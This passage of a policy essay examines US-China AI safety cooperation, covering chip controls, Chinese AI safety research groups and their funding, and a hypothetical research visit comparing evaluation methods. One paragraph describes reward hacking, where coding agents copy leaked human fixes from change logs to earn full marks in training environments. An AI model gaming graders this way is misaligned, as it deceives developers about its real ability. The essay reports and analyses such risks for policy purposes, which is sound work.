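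Chinese participants complain most about chips. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips again, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent defended the restrictions and said an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese scientist could fairly ask why China should help make AI safer for a country that is trying to keep it behind. One reason is that an accident or a terrorist attack could hurt both countries whoever is ahead, though the United States can accept that argument more easily because it has the chips.

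Sun Chenghao of CISS told AFP that discussing chips in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. The governments have instead given AI to their trade teams. A center at Fudan University noted in May that these teams meet often and have a stable channel, but expected the talks to focus more on export controls as a result. The arrangement lets the same officials offer concessions on trade in return for concessions on AI, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs could stop the safety talks, as arms sales to Taiwan have stopped nuclear talks.

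Some Chinese commentators doubt the Americans' motives. Asia Times (2026) describes a common view that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was getting ahead. Comments by former American officials have not always eased these doubts. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the US embassy in Beijing and argues that dialogue lets Americans see China's successes and failures. She asks whether they want to lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it." She was trying to persuade Americans that dialogue is worthwhile, but a Chinese security official could cite her question as a reason to keep China's engineers at home.

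## Building AI safety expertise in China

In 1988, Panofsky had to persuade Chinese weapons scientists to set up an arms control group before he could hold regular talks with such a group. Today, an American who wants to discuss AI safety can choose among more than two dozen Chinese research groups. Their independent members are short of money and permanent jobs, and a visit to America would not provide either.

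### Who does the research

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia's newer counts of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. There are now 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. These figures suggest that monthly output nearly quadrupled in two years, but one month can be unusual and Concordia may have changed what it counts.

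Chinese AI safety papers cover subjects that would be familiar to Western researchers. Some papers explain how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and others test whether models seek power. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, also describes work on making protein-design models safe and on measuring the risk that AI agents will copy themselves.

Shanghai AI Laboratory coauthors roughly one in ten of the papers. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey, describes it as a government-backed institution whose main purpose is to support China's AI industry. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a working group on AI safety at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. AI Safety in China reports that his vice-chairs include people from a police research institute and a state center for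 testing information security. A method that Zhou's staff learn abroad could therefore reach the people who write Chinese standards, including the police, fairly quickly.

One of the vice-chairs works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that tests companies' models. In July 2025 it tested 15 models from three companies but kept most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In February 2026 it added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark that deals with more ordinary problems, such as leaked data and made-up answers.

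China's official counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes is a network of existing organizations. Its usual English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety and describes it as a "research network." DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* quotes its stated role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

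So far the association has been more visible at conferences than in the research literature. It held a side event at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with organizing help from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2025). That July it hosted the first full session on AI safety at China's main AI conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A foreign institute that wanted to test models with a Chinese partner would probably do better to approach Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT.

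CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They run a Chinese AI safety community and talk to company employees, but this is an informal guess. Across nine companies, it would mean 45 to 90 people, fewer than CAEP alone had working on nuclear security and related subjects in 2004. The estimate may already be too low for ByteDance, which, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, has set up a new safety department.

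Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments by April 2025. Few of the large developers publish much evidence of their testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Of those models, 31 had a published safety result, and only nine had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested other models privately. The count also includes models from as far back as 2021, when hardly anyone expected such results, so it probably makes current practice look worse than it is.

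Concordia tests models itself and publishes the trends. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many leading figures in Chinese AI safety trained abroad. Zhou Bowen, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, and Yao's colleague Xue Lan, who works on AI policy, all earned doctorates in the United States. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, earned his in China. Those who studied in America did not go there for AI safety, which barely existed as a field at the time.

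### Who pays

Most of the key groups belong to universities, so the Chinese state presumably pays most of the salaries. Independent researchers have "basically no money," according to Nick Corvino, who wrote an essay on the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk. EconoTimes found no figures to confirm this. Chinese donors gave about 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, but the statistics don't show whether any of it went to AI safety.

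Corvino thinks China's rules on charities favor work inside established institutions. Since 2023 the Charity Law has said that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A private safety company can avoid those rules, but it needs customers who will pay for safety.

### What foreign supporters have tried

MacArthur published its arms control grants in a searchable list. There is no comparable public list of foreign grants for AI safety in China, so outsiders cannot tell how many there have been or what they have achieved. Funders may be keeping these grants private to protect the people they support.

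*On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) names several projects, including Babel Translation, that try to spread Western ideas about AI risk in China. alkjash, who left China at age four, warns that readers there may be more cynical about other people's motives and may see the world through China's past humiliation by foreigners, but admits to relying on intuition and anecdotes. The warning to translators is reasonable, but data on how many people read the translations and what they did afterwards would be better evidence.

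CMLKevin and Sun offer courses, and their students often work at Chinese AI companies. The two want research partners and donations from the West. Helping them may be the most promising kind of support, because their students can use what they learn without changing jobs.

In 2024 Yao and Xue also co-wrote a paper in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper let Chinese officials hear the warning from scientists they already knew, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the dialogues the same people attended.

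Some of the teaching now goes from China to the United States. In October 2026, a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026).

Other ideas remain proposals. *dorms for ai safety* argues that China needs a central hub where people can move into AI safety, because its existing organizations have not brought a community together. *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a 2023 forum post, recommended overpaying researchers to raise the field's status. Bringing researchers to America is harder, and at least one American training program has had trouble with visas for Chinese participants.

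Foreign supporters deserve little credit for the growth in papers. Western researchers defined many of the problems the papers study, but Chinese scientists could read about those problems for free. Chinese AI research grew overall, Chinese models became more capable, and the government started asking for safety standards. These changes are enough to explain most of the increase.

### Reasons to be careful

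Foreign support can hurt its recipients' reputations. The 2023 forum post called effective altruism, the movement behind much Western funding of AI safety, "a toxic brand" in China and advised the field to distance itself from the movement. This was one person's impression, but Chinese researchers also have the Russian cases to consider. A group funded only by an American foundation would be easy to portray as an American project.

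Money meant to make Chinese models safer can also make them more capable. Developers train AI agents on practice tasks that a computer grades. If the task is to fix a bug and the software's change log still contains the human programmer's fix, the agent can copy it and get full marks. It then learns to look for ways to cheat. CMLKevin and Sun write that two thirds of the training environments released by the Chinese company Xiaomi had leaks of this kind. They want to place people inside Chinese companies to find and repair such tasks. But an agent that can no longer copy the answer has to learn to fix the bug, so an American donor who funded the repairs would be paying to make a Chinese company's agent better at programming as well as less likely to cheat.

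The word "safety" also covers censorship. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the human rights group HRIC, cites a study that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A program that reliably finds bomb-making advice in a model's answers could also find criticism of the Communist Party if given different examples. Tests for whether an agent escapes from a sealed environment would be much harder to use for censorship.

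Outsiders may also misjudge what the Chinese government worries about. A state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering." *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible.

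Then in November the party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Still, a foundation that had concluded in September that the party did not care about loss of control would have had to reconsider in November.

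Officials' motives are harder to determine than their stated views. When there was talk of restricting access to Chinese open-source models, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether officials were worried about alignment or about know-how leaking abroad.

### What Chinese experts want

Xiao Qian, a Chinese expert at CISS, considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared." Her examples include technical exchanges on safety evaluation and exercises that the two countries could run jointly or in parallel.

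In remarks translated by AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance center at Fudan University, favors mutual exchange on how to evaluate models and attack them in tests. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. So an American university that offered to "train" Chinese evaluators might get a cooler response than one that proposed to compare methods. Cai also worries that governments will use AI security as an excuse to restrict scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

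Some Chinese experts question the American claim to lead on AI safety. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks, reports that they believe China already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI regulation while the United States has no federal AI law. They also fear that joint evaluations could let American intelligence collect information about Chinese companies. They would find it easier to let Americans query a model than to hand over its code and weights. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

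Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) that Chinese leaders came to believe climate change was a serious problem for China, and that AI safety must likewise become a domestic priority, not a foreign demand. If so, foreigners can help most by giving Chinese experts good evidence to use in their own arguments. The comparison has limits, because cleaner energy also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and created export industries, while safety testing offers companies fewer such rewards.

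### What carries over from arms control

In the 1980s China badly wanted American physicists' help, and after Panofsky helped with the Beijing collider, the Chinese were willing to listen to him about nuclear weapons. Chinese AI companies most want advanced chips, which the US government is restricting. American safety researchers can still offer their experience with dangerous AI abilities. Estimates collected by Geopolitechs put the best Chinese models roughly six to twelve months behind the best American ones, so Americans usually encounter such an ability first. But the people who know most about it work for companies that would not show an unreleased model to a Chinese visitor.

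In 1988, China also had few people who knew arms control, so a year at Stanford could supply knowledge that was hard to get in Beijing. Today, a good Chinese machine learning researcher can read papers to learn most of what is publicly known about testing models. According to CMLKevin and Sun, project leaders prefer to have senior researchers make models more capable, and companies consider delays too costly. A fellowship doesn't change those priorities. Zhu Guangya could create arms control posts at institutes under his authority, but a visiting AI researcher returns to whatever job their employer will fund.

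AI exchanges are easier in one respect because some of the experts work at the companies that build the models. A researcher who learns of a better safety test can use it on the company's next model, whereas an IAPCM physicist who learned a better way to monitor a test ban could only advise the government and wait for a treaty. However, nobody in Chinese AI has Zhu's position. Zhou Bowen can influence standards, but he does not run DeepSeek or Alibaba, so Americans would need contacts at several companies as well as in the government.

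The last big difference is that much AI research is public. Chinese companies release many models with open weights, which anyone can download and study, and Concordia judged in its newsletter in October 2026 that China's new export controls would not end this. Visiting researchers can therefore study the actual systems without seeing anything secret, while arms control fellows could not discuss how their countries' warheads worked. Researchers also have less need to travel, but if they stayed home they would miss unpublished details, such as which tests failed and why, and the chance to get to know people well enough to ask them an awkward question by phone.

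### A six-month visit

Suppose a researcher at a Shanghai university who tests AI models wants to spend six months at an American university. She and her host want to know why Chinese and American laboratories get different scores for the same model.

A Chinese AI safety researcher who wants to visit an American university needs permission from her own university, which is a state employer. Her dean may hesitate because officials have reportedly advised against visiting the United States, even if no rule forbids the trip. The American university sponsors her exchange visa, and a consular officer then applies the 2020 proclamation on military-civil fusion. The list of organizations it covers is secret, so she cannot know in advance whether it will bar her.

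The host also has to check American export rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. Research intended for publication is generally exempt. The visitor and her host can stay within that exemption by using only open-weight models and published tests, and by agreeing at the start to publish everything. This would also reduce her risk under China's secrecy and export laws.

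Funding a visiting researcher is simpler if the money stays in America. A foundation could pay the host university, which would pay her living costs. If the foundation paid her laboratory in Shanghai instead, China's law on foreign nonprofits would apply, and a Chinese partner might have to receive the money in its own bank account and keep separate records of it.

The research could begin by comparing how a Chinese and an American laboratory test the same model. Suppose the model succeeds at a hacking task on 10 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The Chinese laboratory gives it one attempt per task and reports a success rate of 10 percent. The American laboratory gives it ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the American laboratory reports about 65 percent. A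 Chinese official might think the Americans were exaggerating the danger, and an American might think the Chinese were hiding it, although both laboratories had measured the same thing correctly.

Two months would probably be enough to find differences like this one. The pair could spend the rest of the visit running both sets of tests on the same models and writing a common procedure in English and Chinese. Zhou Bowen has called for countries to explore recognizing each other's evaluation results, which they could hardly do without such a procedure.

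| Party | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor | Joint publications and colleagues she can call later | Suspicion at home, or a visa refusal after months of planning |
| Her university | Results that foreigners are more likely to trust | She takes a job abroad |
| The host university | Learns how Chinese laboratories test models | Critics accuse it of training a rival |
| The US government | A better idea of what Chinese safety scores mean | Better ways to draw out a model's abilities reach Chinese developers |
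| The Chinese government | A say in how others judge Chinese models | Americans learn the weaknesses of Chinese models |

The risks to both sides look modest if the pair use only public material. The research benefits are also modest, since two careful groups could do much of the research by video call. The visit makes more sense if the visitor has a permanent post to return to and some connection with Zhou's working group or a company's safety team. If she cannot get a visa, the two could still do the project by meeting in Singapore for a few weeks, though they would lose the months of daily contact.

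If her laboratory still used the common procedure a year later and a Chinese company had adopted it, that would suggest the visit had worked. A paper at the end of the visit would not show this, because good researchers write papers anyway.
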